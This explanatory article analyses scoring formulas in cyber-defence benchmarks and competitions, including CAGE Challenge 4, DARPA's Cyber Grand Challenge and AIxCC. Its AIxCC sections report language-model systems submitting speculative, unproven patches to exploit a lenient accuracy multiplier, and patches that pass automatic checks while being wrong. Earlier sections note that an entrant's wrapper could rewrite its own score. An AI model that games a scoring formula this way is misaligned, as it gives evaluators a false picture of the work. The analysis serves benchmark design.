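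The score depends even more on the attacker. Rice and colleagues designed Wrecker by hand, changing the action probabilities of the challenge's standard red agent. Once the standard agent has root access to a machine and still has part of the network to explore, it uses half its moves to explore and half on the two actions that hurt blue directly, stopping services and degrading users' work. Wrecker uses 5% of its moves to explore and 95% on harm. It also reaches root faster and tends to return to machines it already holds. Against Wrecker, the restore penalty falls to 6.6% of KEEP's loss, so the attacker also affects how much each penalty contributes to the score.

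H-MARL Expert and KEEP both lose about six times as much against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. H-MARL Expert scores -842.76 against Wrecker and stays ahead of KEEP, so their order holds under a severe change of opponent, but other rankings might not. The organisers tested the best agents from the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers in a later paper, but the leaderboard lists only scores against the standard attacker.

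### Restoring the right machines for a worse score

Some researchers report a defender's recovery precision alongside its score. This is the share of its restores, or of its restores and removes together, that targeted the right machines. Like the ground truth score, it can use the simulator's record of what red actually holds. Rice and colleagues show that higher recovery precision can accompany a lower reward.

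The paper counts a restore as correct if red still held the machine just before the restore finished. KEEP's restores are correct 45.6% of the time. Red is present on only 18.9% of the machines that blue can restore, averaged over all steps, so KEEP does far better than chance. The paper also tests KEEP with a simple supervisor that reads the true state of the network. Whenever red holds a machine, the supervisor orders the responsible agent to restore it; otherwise, KEEP acts as usual. With the supervisor, 65.2% of restores are correct, and the incorrect ones come mostly from KEEP's own choices.

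The supervised team scored -520.29 and beat KEEP alone in 1 of 100 episodes. The supervisor kept repeating its orders while agents were busy. It sent about 402 orders per episode, and only about 74 ran. Rice and colleagues then had it wait until each agent was free.

| | KEEP alone | Supervisor repeats orders | Supervisor waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct restores | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
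| Supervisor's orders per episode | none | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Score | -187.32 | -520.29 | -192.84 |
| Extra restore charge compared with KEEP | | 364.4 | 36.9 |
| Points saved on all other penalties | | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The two supervised teams executed the same actions in all 100 episodes, so they protected the network equally well, and slightly better than KEEP did. But one of them lost 327 more points for orders that never ran. Even the patient supervisor only matched KEEP's score. Its extra restores saved 31.4 points but incurred 36.9 points in penalties, and the difference of 5.5 is within the noise. Knowing exactly which machines red holds doesn't determine whether restoring each one is worth the one-point penalty.

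Precision also depends on what counts as correct. If a restore is correct whenever some alert has named the machine since its last restore or remove, KEEP's precision rises from 45.6% to 71.6% for the same restores. Ordinary users set off false alerts, and an alert stays on the list until blue deals with the machine, so a slow defender builds up a long list of targets that all count as correct. ACDZero, a defender that plans ahead by searching possible sequences of actions, reports 71% precision against 61% for KEEP but doesn't define a correct restore, so the gap can't be interpreted. The timing of the check matters too. Rice and colleagues first checked each machine after the restore had finished, which counted every successful restore as a mistake and put KEEP's precision below 1%.

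Discarded orders had misled the researchers in other ways. For the first month of the study, their supervisor didn't check whether an agent was busy before sending it an order. In tests against Wrecker, the supervisor recovered 48.7% of the extra damage for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, and the researchers concluded that a hierarchical defender was harder to direct. Once the supervisor waited for agents to be free, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%. H-MARL Expert's agents are busy more of the time, so more of their orders had been discarded. The apparent harm that decoys did to a supervised defender also shrank, from 244 points to 41.

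### The maintainers' position

The benchmark's maintainers regard the discarding as intended. Rice and colleagues cite an April 2024 thread in which the challenge lead explained that the simulator ignores additional actions while a blue agent is executing one. This rule is reasonable, because a technician who has started reinstalling a machine can't usefully start again halfway through, and the README does tell agents to wait. Rice and colleagues also call the design sound, but they object to the missing error message, the missing "in progress" field, and above all to penalizing agents for actions that the simulator has discarded.

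The documentation gives little help with any of this. The reference page for *SimulationController*, the CAGE Challenge component that handles orders, lists actions in progress but doesn't explain what happens to an order sent to a busy agent. It also lists a function that should break the reward down by machine, but Rice and colleagues found that calling it produces an error. The official evaluation script doesn't save the reward for each step either, so an entrant who relied on its output would have had no easy way to notice the penalty for restores. Some people did know about the penalty, and the H-MARL paper mentions it.

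In another 2024 thread, about restore penalties that the simulator failed to track for certain agents, the maintainers wrote that they would probably update the documentation rather than the code, because changing the code would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. That concern also applies to removing the penalty for discarded orders, which would raise some defenders' scores and leave others unchanged. It is a weaker argument against listing the penalty in the README, since that would change no scores.

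An open report in the simulator's issue tracker also describes a more serious weakness. The evaluation script adds up the rewards returned by the entrant's own wrapper, the code that sits between the agents and the simulator, so an entrant could rewrite the score. Rice and colleagues don't suggest that anyone did. TTCP has the right to disqualify entrants who exploit such a mechanism, but the organisers would have to notice it first.

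### How far the findings reach, and what to disclose

The audit is a preprint about one benchmark and two learned defenders. The problem of discarded orders can't arise in CAGE Challenge 2, where every action finishes in one step, and nobody has established whether other simulators have it. Rice and colleagues also didn't run a defender built on the documented observation, the kind to which their criticism most applies. They estimated its results by switching off the checks in defenders that have them, but a defender trained without the information those checks use might learn to space out its restores. The supervisor was a script, so the results are little evidence of how a human operator would perform. However, Rice and colleagues released their code and the records behind their numbers, and the central claim is easy to test by sending a few restores to a busy agent.

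They propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score should disclose five things:

- **The defender:** which trained weights and which version of the code produced the score, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retraining.
- **Sampling and spread:** whether actions were random or greedy, the seeds for the environment and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any "±" refers to.
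- **Criterion and scenario:** what the authors scored and on which version of the network, and for a precision, what made a restore correct.
- **The attacker:** which red agent the defender faced.
- **Counting:** whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions executed, how many restores there were of each, and whether every agent's orders passed through the part of the simulator that applies the charge.

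Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons, including the official leaderboard, against the first four items, and none met them all. HC-MARL's table, for example, compares a team of seven agents with teams of five. The fifth item requires no change to the simulator. Each restore order lowers the score by exactly one point, so a reader who knows how many orders a defender sent can remove that penalty and compare old results with new ones.

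## Scoring formulas in machine-against-machine competitions

A blue agent in a CAGE Challenge learns by trial and error what its score rewards. In a competition between complete autonomous systems, the teams behind them can also read the scoring rules and design for them. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two such competitions with millions of dollars in prizes. The scoring formula for the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, multiplied its main terms, while the formula for the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, added most of its main terms.

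### Availability, security and evaluation

The entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers wrote small network services with deliberate flaws and gave each system the compiled code. A system could submit a repaired version of a service, called a replacement binary, and a proof of vulnerability against the original.

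Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they designed the scoring. They needed more than a measure of security, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. They therefore scored each service as a product:

$$\text{Score} = \text{Availability} \times \text{Security} \times \text{Evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, functionality and performance. Functionality depended on the share of automated tests that the replacement passed. Performance depended on the worst of the replacement's overheads in memory, processor time and file size, with file size counting a quarter as much as the others. In the qualifier, overheads up to 10% carried no penalty, and an overhead of 100% reduced availability to zero. The final lowered the penalty-free limit to 5%. Security measured how well the replacement withstood proofs of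 vulnerability, and evaluation rewarded a system for its own proofs of vulnerability.

Price and colleagues multiplied the factors so that a team couldn't win by excelling at only one. A dead service with perfect security and a successful proof scored 0 out of 4 under multiplication, but would have scored 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 out of 5 if the factors had been added.

Because the component scores were multiplied, the same mistake also lost more points for a system that was scoring well elsewhere. A patch that reduced a service's availability by a tenth lost 0.4 points if the system was otherwise perfect, but only 0.1 if rivals had breached the service and the system had proved no vulnerabilities.

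### Doing nothing in the qualifier and the final

The qualifier gave each system 131 programs and 24 hours. The organisers already had a working proof for every deliberate flaw, and security was 0 if the replacement stopped none of these reference proofs. Otherwise it was

$$\text{Security} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{ref}} + S_{\text{con}}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{ref}}$ measured how well the replacement stopped the reference proofs. $S_{\text{con}}$ was 1 if it also stopped every proof that other entrants had submitted, and 0 if it didn't. Evaluation was 2 for a working proof and 1 without one. The qualifier was online and open to many entrants, so a team could have registered fake rivals whose attacks it knew how to stop. Requiring a defence against the reference proofs made this tactic much less useful.

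The final on August 4, 2016 had seven systems and ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the event's archive. The systems now attacked each other. In each round, a service's security score was 2, or 1 if a rival proved a vulnerability in it. Its evaluation score was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked through that service. The organisers dropped the reference proofs because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, which would break the proofs.

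This table gives the scores that Price and colleagues calculated for four strategies with perfect availability. For the final, they assumed a single rival that does nothing.

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, repairing a service raised a system's score only if somebody would otherwise have broken in. For each service, a system that did nothing scored 2 points in a round without a successful attack and 1 point in a round with one.

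Replacing a program also took the service offline for one round, during which rivals could download the new version and study it. Availability was 0 for that round, which made the team's whole score for the service 0, including any points from attacking. The designers wanted to reflect the harm downtime causes in practice and discourage teams from replacing programs constantly. A system that behaved like the Yawning Titan agents, which restored a machine on every step, would have scored nothing.

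### When a patch pays

Suppose rivals successfully attack an unpatched service in a share $p$ of rounds. If we ignore the evaluation factor, the service averages $2 - p$ points per round. A patched service scores 0 in its first round and then $2a$ per round, where $a$ is its availability, provided nobody breaches it. With $n$ rounds left, patching pays when

$$2a(n-1) > (2-p)\,n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.9$, an unpatched service earns 1.7 points per round and a patched one earns 1.8. Patching gains 0.1 points per round, so it takes more than 18 rounds to make up for the lost round. With $a = 0.85$, both earn 1.7, so patching never makes up for the lost round. The table shows the smallest number of rounds that makes a patch worthwhile.

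| Availability after patching | Attacked in 10% of rounds | 30% | 50% | Every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.95 | Never | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | Never | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.85 | Never | Never | 9 | 3 |

Restoring the evaluation factor doesn't change the comparison if the system's own attacks succeed equally often either way, because the factor multiplies both sides by the same number.

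Estimating $p$ was the hard part for a competitor. Rivals proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services in the final. Suppose a system could make perfect patches and had to either patch everything in advance or wait for a successful attack. Patching early loses 2 points on each of the 62 services that nobody breaches. On each of the other 20, it saves 1 point for every round the waiting system would be breached before its patch took effect. Patching everything early therefore scores higher only if the waiting system would suffer an average of more than 62 × 2 / 20 = 6.2 breached rounds on each of those 20 services, so a system that reacted within a round or two did better to wait.

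Price and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but few teams seem to have played this way. One team replaced all but three of its services and another replaced half, apparently without regard to whether anyone had attacked them. A third team's system did wait for an attack, but the team had removed its code for responding to poor availability at the last minute, so when a replacement broke a service, the system didn't fix it.

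### An idle system in third place

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the final and $2 million. TECHx's Xandra came second, and DARPA took two more days to confirm that Shellphish's Mechanical Phish had come third, winning $750,000 (DARPA, 2016). The survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor who later claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing and found that it would have placed third.

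Such a simulation has to assume how the rivals would have behaved. They might have attacked more often if an entrant never patched, since a proof that worked once would keep working. Every successful attack on that entrant would also have raised their scores. Third place is therefore only an estimate, but a high placing is plausible, because an idle system would have earned 2 points per round on each of the 62 services that nobody breached.

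The survey treats the result as a warning that reducing security to a single number can encourage bad security. But the design has a reasonable defence. It is sensible for a company to leave a working service alone when nobody can break into it, and a hasty patch can do more damage than the flaw. The final measured whether a system did better than leaving services alone, and for most services no competitor showed that a change was needed.

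But the organisers knew how to exploit a flaw in every one of those programs. The idle system would have scored well because its rivals failed to find most of these flaws, but it would have scored 0 in the qualifier. Price and colleagues suggest that using reference proofs in the final might have given teams more reason to defend their services.

### How teams played the final

The performance measure caused some of the other distortions. Each system could put a filter in front of its services to block attacks. To stop teams from shifting heavy computation onto the filter, the organisers also measured elapsed time. Most teams then avoided filters, and some said afterwards that they couldn't predict the penalty. The few filters that appeared were simple and cut off sessions that seemed to refer to the "magic page", a block of secret data. An attacker could prove a vulnerability by leaking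 four bytes of it.

Measuring elapsed time gave attackers a second way to hurt a rival. After scoring, one team's proofs started an infinite loop that used up processor time on the victim's machine and could slow its other services. The organisers had limited each system to ten attacks per round on each rival's service to prevent flooding, but one attack was enough to start a loop. The organisers didn't check whether the loops lowered anyone's score. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements, so the tactic could plausibly have worked.

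Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few teams launched generic ones whenever they had nothing better. One system guessed the secret data at random and was right once, but at least twice it replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring. Failed attacks could still help a team by hiding its real ones in the traffic and giving rivals more to analyse.

The organisers hoped the performance penalties would lead teams to fix specific flaws instead of adding general protections, which use more memory and processor time. But the services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. The organisers therefore padded each program with a PDF and a calculation over its contents. Teams could delete the padding and use the freed resources for general protections, and many replacement programs used less memory or processor time than the originals.

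Because rivals could download replacement programs, some teams also used deception. One team planted a flaw in most of its programs that was easy to find but that attackers could never reach on the competition's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams added back doors in case a rival copied their patched programs, but no rival did. The organisers had wanted teams to look for flaws that rivals' patches introduced by accident, but they found no evidence that anyone exploited one.

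Price and colleagues now recommend telling competitors exactly what the organisers measure. They had withheld the details of their performance measure, partly to prevent gaming, and let teams test their programs against it. As a result, some teams modelled it incorrectly. The AICA Challenge could face the same problem, since it withholds its weights to prevent gaming. Price and colleagues also advise organisers to test a formula on imaginary teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing. They had done this themselves, so they knew what an idle system could earn in the final, but they couldn't work out from the formula how few attacks would succeed.

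### The AI Cyber Challenge formula

The AI Cyber Challenge moved from small custom programs to real open-source software in C and Java, and the competing systems used language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a final in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Members of three finalist teams and staff of the contractor that ran the competition helped write the paper, so they had unusually good access to the data but aren't independent.

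The systems didn't attack each other's services, as language-model agents do in some other contests. They looked for flaws, most of which the organisers had inserted, and tried to fix them. *DARPA's AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for each challenge as

$$\text{Score} = M\,(D + R + A + B)$$

where $D$ is for discovering vulnerabilities, $R$ for repairing them, $A$ for assessing bug reports and $B$ for "bundles" that link related findings. $M$ is the accuracy multiplier. A team's total is the sum of its challenge scores.

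A proof of vulnerability is worth $2\tau$ points, a patch $6\tau$ and a correct verdict on a bug report $1\tau$. The time multiplier is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}$$

so a submission loses half its value by the deadline. A bundle that correctly links a proof to a patch earns half of their combined value, and a link to a matching bug report adds up to 3 points. An incorrect bundle loses points instead. Zhang and colleagues explain that patches carry the most weight because they solve a developer's problem, whereas a proof only demonstrates it.

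If $r$ is the share of a system's submissions on a challenge that are accurate, then

$$M = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

Proofs that don't work, patches that fix nothing, duplicate patches, wrong verdicts and wrong bundles all count as inaccurate. A patch that builds but fails the functionality tests doesn't reduce accuracy, because developers normally revise a patch after such a failure. Duplicate proofs don't reduce accuracy either, but only the last one scores, and it is worth less because it was submitted later.

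Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours. A system submits a proof after 3 hours, earning 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a working patch after 6 hours, earning 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling them correctly earns another 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The system also submits two patches that don't stop the crash. Three of its five submissions are accurate, so $M = 1 - 0.4^4 = 0.9744$, which lowers the score by less than a quarter of a point, to 9.14.

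If the patch fixed a different flaw from the one in the proof, the bundle would subtract 3.125 points and lower the accuracy to two in five, for a score of 2.72. With no bundle, the system would score 5.86. Bundling therefore raises the expected score if the system estimates at least about a 49% chance that the patch and the proof involve the same flaw.

### Guessing at patches

The multiplier barely reduces the score until accuracy is poor.

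| Accurate submissions | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

As a result, a few wrong guesses reduce the score only slightly. If the same system had not submitted its two failed patches, and it submitted a speculative patch just before the deadline, it would earn 3 points if the patch were correct and lose 0.04 points if it were wrong. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1%. After three wrong guesses, the next one needs a chance of about 12%. A wrong patch loses no points on a challenge where the system would otherwise score nothing.

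Three of the seven systems could submit patches for flaws they hadn't proved. FuzzingBrain's *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* describes a method that considers every function changed by a code update, or asks a language model to rate functions from 1 to 10. To limit the damage from wrong patches, the system held back patches for unproven flaws until half the time had passed, when a patch was worth at most 4.5 points. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and also checked how well its other patches had done. Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

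Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, could also generate patches without proofs, but after long debate and internal tests it decided not to submit them. It puts its own accuracy at 91% and Theori's at 44%, which correspond to multipliers of 0.9999 and 0.9044. Theori actually lost about 7% of its points, less than its multiplier suggests, because the formula applies the multiplier to each challenge separately and many of the bad submissions were concentrated in a few challenges.

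The accuracy penalty moved Theori from second place to third. Theori would have had 227.0 points without it, ahead of Trail of Bits with 220.0, but finished 8.7 points behind. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million (Trail of Bits, 2025).

Theori may have gained more points than it lost by guessing, meaning submitting patches without proofs. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind, which would have been worth between 9 and 18 points before bundles and the multiplier. Theori's entire accuracy penalty was 16.3 points, and part of it came from failed proofs and from bursts of invalid patches that better duplicate checks might have prevented.

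For a software maintainer, though, this penalty is probably too lenient. Only 23% of FuzzingBrain's patches were accurate, yet it lost just 8% of its points. A maintainer who had to review four patches to find a good one would probably stop reading them. The multiplier does prevent brute force, since hundreds of wrong submissions would reduce a challenge score to almost nothing.

### What the final ranking rewarded

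The points in each category below are after the accuracy penalty.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
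| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

The formula favoured repair, as DARPA intended. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, largely because a bug stopped it from submitting many of its patches.

Bundles supplied about a quarter of all points, and 91 of the 99 were correct, although lkmidas (2025), in a recap of the final, calls bundles a "risky bonus submission". Most systems built their patches from their own proofs, so they already had the pairings. The bundle term mainly added 50% to the value of having both a proof and a patch. One of the eight wrong bundles was a mismatch, and the other seven contained patches that didn't work. A failed patch has no value, so a bundle that paired one with a proof lost at most 1 point.

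The points for verdicts on bug reports were a weak measure of how well systems could tell valid reports from false ones. The organisers sent 13 reports, of which 8 were valid, so a system that called every report correct would have been right 8 times. The two teams with the most points for verdicts were right 10 and 9 times. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and FuzzingBrain avoided guessing by confirming reports but never rejecting one, so they could not score on the five false ones.

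The formula also left some room for hurting rivals. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes how, in the semifinal, a team had to submit its own proof with each patch. Zhang and colleagues say this disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, teams could submit patches separately, and the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs for the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team's proofs could therefore defeat a rival's patch and lower the rival's accuracy. Unlike the infinite loops of 2016, this tactic improved the scoring, because a patch that fails against a rival's proof is incomplete.

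Much of the gap between teams came from how reliably their systems ran and had little to do with finding or fixing flaws. The network analysis tool Wireshark, one of the projects, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it crashed the systems of both Trail of Bits and Theori, whose scores levelled off partway through. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and then produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which could score only once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system was bad at finding or fixing flaws, although a company choosing a tool would also care about crashes.

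Theori notes that the amount a team spent didn't count toward its score. Even so, the ranking by language model spending closely matched the final ranking, with only Theori and FuzzingBrain out of order. Theori, Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta earned the most points per dollar, apparently in that order. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams together found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43, at about $152 per successful task.

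### Patches that pass and rules that need a judge

A patch earned its 6 points by passing tests that can miss a bad repair. Zhang and colleagues ran two general patching tools on the competition's inserted flaws and reviewed the results by hand. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of a simpler tool's were wrong. Some stopped an infinite loop by imposing an arbitrary limit on iterations. One changed how a program unpacked symbolic links when it only needed to reject dangerous ones. The final used a stricter check that included the rival teams' proofs, but a proof can show only that a crash is still possible, not that a patch has changed what the program does.

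DARPA dealt with part of this problem through rules instead of the formula. The scoring guide bans "Superman" defences, such as fixing a memory error by removing every instruction that frees memory. It also states that the formula may have loopholes, and that exploiting the formula without addressing vulnerabilities is against the spirit of the competition. The organisers reserved the right to audit submissions by hand and disqualify teams. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, by contrast, the designers ruled out expert judgement in scoring because there were too many submissions to review.

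## Comparing and training attackers and defenders against each other

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, every system faced rivals that were trying to beat it. A blue agent in a cyber gym usually trains against a scripted attacker instead, and it can do well by learning the script's patterns. A red agent that also learns should be a tougher opponent, but the designers then have to write a reward function for the attacker too.

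### What a zero-sum reward assumes

The simplest option is to give red the negative of blue's reward. This makes the game zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a general-sum game, each side's reward is defined separately, so both can lose from the same event.

Suppose red wants to steal data through a file-sharing service, which blue can either keep running or shut down. Using invented numbers, red gains 4 points and blue loses 10 if red steals the data. If blue shuts the service down, it loses 4 points because its users need the service. Red loses 1 point for wasted effort if it attacks a service that is down.

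| Red | Blue | Blue's payoff | Red's own payoff | Red's zero-sum reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Keeps the service running | -10 | +4 | +10 |
| Attacks | Shuts it down | -4 | -1 | +4 |
| Stays out | Keeps the service running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out | Shuts it down | -4 | 0 | +4 |

When red attacks and blue shuts the service down, both sides lose. If red is a thief with these payoffs, it will stay out when blue shuts the service down more than 80% of the time. The zero-sum reward instead models an attacker that gains 4 points whenever users lose the service, even if the attacker did nothing. Attacking is never worse than staying out for that attacker, so blue's best policy is to keep the service off permanently.

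The zero-sum assumption is safe for blue because a permanent shutdown limits its loss to 4 points, whatever red's goal is. If blue knows that red is a thief, it can announce that it will shut the service down 81% of the time, which deters the attack and lowers blue's average loss to 3.24. But if red is actually a saboteur and attacks anyway, blue loses 5.14. Planning for a pure saboteur makes sense for a military base at war, as in CAGE Challenge 4, but less sense for a company worried about stolen data.

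Hemberg and colleagues extended CAGE Challenge 4 so that red teams could learn too. Their red team gains reward when a user can't work, even if blue's own action stopped the user. Red could therefore gain reward by provoking blue into restoring machines, which a real saboteur might also try. Blue isn't penalized when red stays quietly on a machine, so a red agent rewarded only through blue's penalties would have no reason to do that, and blue would never train against a patient spy.

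The alternative is to give the red agent its own aims. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) describes red agents whose reward functions came from strategies that the telecoms company BT worked out with its offensive security team. These strategies included reaching a target as fast as possible, taking the stealthiest path to it, and remaining in the network undetected. Designers then have to guess what real attackers will aim for, but the guess is at least explicit.

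### Coevolution

When attackers and defenders learn by adapting to each other, they can go in circles without either side improving. Suppose blue can guard one of three servers and red can attack one, in a zero-sum game. Blue loses 6 points if red attacks server A unguarded, 3 for server B and 1 for server C, and loses nothing if it guards the server red attacks. If blue guards A, red does best by attacking B. Blue then switches to guarding B, so red goes back to A. Blue returns to A in response, and the cycle repeats.

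Hemberg and colleagues trained their teams with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate controllers, score them, and produce the next generation by randomly changing and combining the better ones. Some controllers were tables of action probabilities and others were short Python programs. In coevolution, each of ten red candidates played each of ten blue ones, and a candidate's score was its average result. For comparison, they also evolved one side against a fixed opponent.

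Teams that evolved against a fixed opponent reached higher peaks and stayed there longer. Under coevolution, both sides had lower peaks and milder lows, and their performance fluctuated. The teams with a fixed opponent were scored against the one opponent they had adapted to, so their higher peaks are not evidence of better defenders. The fluctuations are expected from the three-server example, but they could also be partly noise, because the slow simulator limited each pairing to two episodes of 75 steps. The challenge's leaderboard uses 100 episodes of 500 steps.

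Controllers in the form of Python programs, which could make an action depend on what the agent had observed, gave the best team performance. A win for red or blue in this kind of experiment may therefore depend partly on how easily the algorithm could search that side's strategies, not just on the payoffs.

### The double oracle algorithm

The double oracle algorithm avoids the circling by keeping every earlier policy in play. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response, the policy that does best against a given opponent. In the three-server game, the algorithm works like this:

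1. Each side starts with a few policies. Suppose blue can only guard A and red can only attack A.
2. The algorithm works out the average payoff for every pairing and puts the results in a table. At this point the only entry is zero.
3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the table. This is a pair of mixtures, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing its own mixture alone.
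4. Each side looks for a best response to the other's mixture among all possible policies, including those outside the table. Red finds that attacking B earns 3 points.
5. If a response improves on the equilibrium payoff, the algorithm adds it to the table and returns to step 2. If neither side can improve, it stops.

Red adds an attack on B, and in the next round blue adds guarding B. In the new equilibrium, blue guards A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, while red attacks A one-third of the time and B two-thirds. Blue loses 2 points on average. Attacking C would earn red only 1 point, so the algorithm stops without adding C to the table. Being able to leave out policies like this makes the algorithm attractive for games with far too many policies to list.

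With exact best responses, the double oracle algorithm reaches an equilibrium of the full game, as *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) adds the condition that both sides have a finite number of policies. Reaching equilibrium can still take a very long time. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove exponential lower bounds that cover partially observable games, which include most cyber gyms. These bounds are for the worst case and depend on how the algorithm chooses between equally good options.

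Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute in a cyber gym, so researchers approximate them with reinforcement learning, which requires a training run for each new policy. A further difficulty is that an agent may be able to act on any subset of the network's devices in a single step, and 20 devices have about a million subsets. *CyGym* (2025) addresses this by building up a good combination piece by piece, using a learned estimate of each action's value.

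Approximation also makes the stopping rule less reliable. If a newly trained attacker can't improve on the current mixture, blue may have no weakness left, or the training run may have missed one.

### How much a new attacker can gain

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies a modified double oracle to deep reinforcement learning for cyber defence. It adds potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up the training of each response and in theory doesn't change which response is best. It also uses several learning methods to generate responses in the same round. A research group can therefore add its own algorithm and see whether the equilibrium mixture includes that algorithm's responses, which is a harder test than beating one scripted opponent.

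Miles reports results for an earlier version of this idea from BAE Systems, a defence company. The measure is exploitability, meaning how much red gains by switching from its current mixture to the best response it can find.

| Gym | Training method | Exploitability at the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | -12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

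A true best response can never do worse than the current mixture, because red could keep playing that mixture. In the first result, the final value of -12.50 therefore means that the last training run produced an attacker 12.50 points worse than the ones red already had. Miles describes the fall from 39.52 as a 132% reduction that left red unable to win, but it is only evidence that PPO couldn't find a weakness in blue, and a better training method might find one. The fall is still encouraging, since the same method found a large weakness at the start.

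Exploitability measures how badly a defender can do against an attacker optimized to beat it, which a leaderboard score doesn't. KEEP's loss in CAGE Challenge 4 grew about sixfold against one attacker that Rice and colleagues designed by hand. A double oracle algorithm searches for such attackers automatically and trains the defender against them. But it takes the reward function as given. If the penalty table penalizes quiet intruders too lightly, the resulting defender will be robust only as measured by that table.

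### Twenty-three matches between language-model agents

Language-model agents can also play against each other on real machines. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches to test whether such agents are better at attack or defence. Both teams used the agent CAI with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. In each match, the two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines on Hack The Box, a training platform. Each team ran an attacking (red) agent and a defending (blue) agent at the same time for 15 minutes.

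A team could earn up to 500 points: 100 for a user flag on the rival's machine, 200 for a root flag, and up to 200 for keeping its own services available, given in two awards of up to 100 each during the match. The scores were general-sum, since losing a flag didn't lower the victim's total and both teams could do well. But the platform declared the team with the higher total the winner, which made the result zero-sum.

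Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In nine of them, neither team captured a flag and both kept full availability, so the score was 200 to 200. Two more were tied at 175 and at 100. In the last, one team captured a user flag but lost 100 points of availability, and the other did neither. In four of the draws, at least one red agent had broken in, but the platform gave no points for access without a flag.

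Availability also decided most of the matches that had a winner. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those three both teams had captured one, so flags decided only one match. In another match, a team that patched a flaw lost 200 to 171 to a rival whose blue agent had found and patched nothing.

A team that did nothing would have scored 200 points if its services had stayed up. Of the 46 teams, 17 scored less than that, 24 scored the same, and 5 scored more. Similarly, an idle system might have placed third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. However, the services might not have stayed up on their own, since in two matches both teams lost availability although neither had patched anything.

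### Is attack or defence ahead?

The study's main comparison uses success rates across the 46 team deployments, not match scores. The success rate for defence drops as the definition of success becomes stricter.

| Event | Deployments | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Blue patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
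| Blue patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
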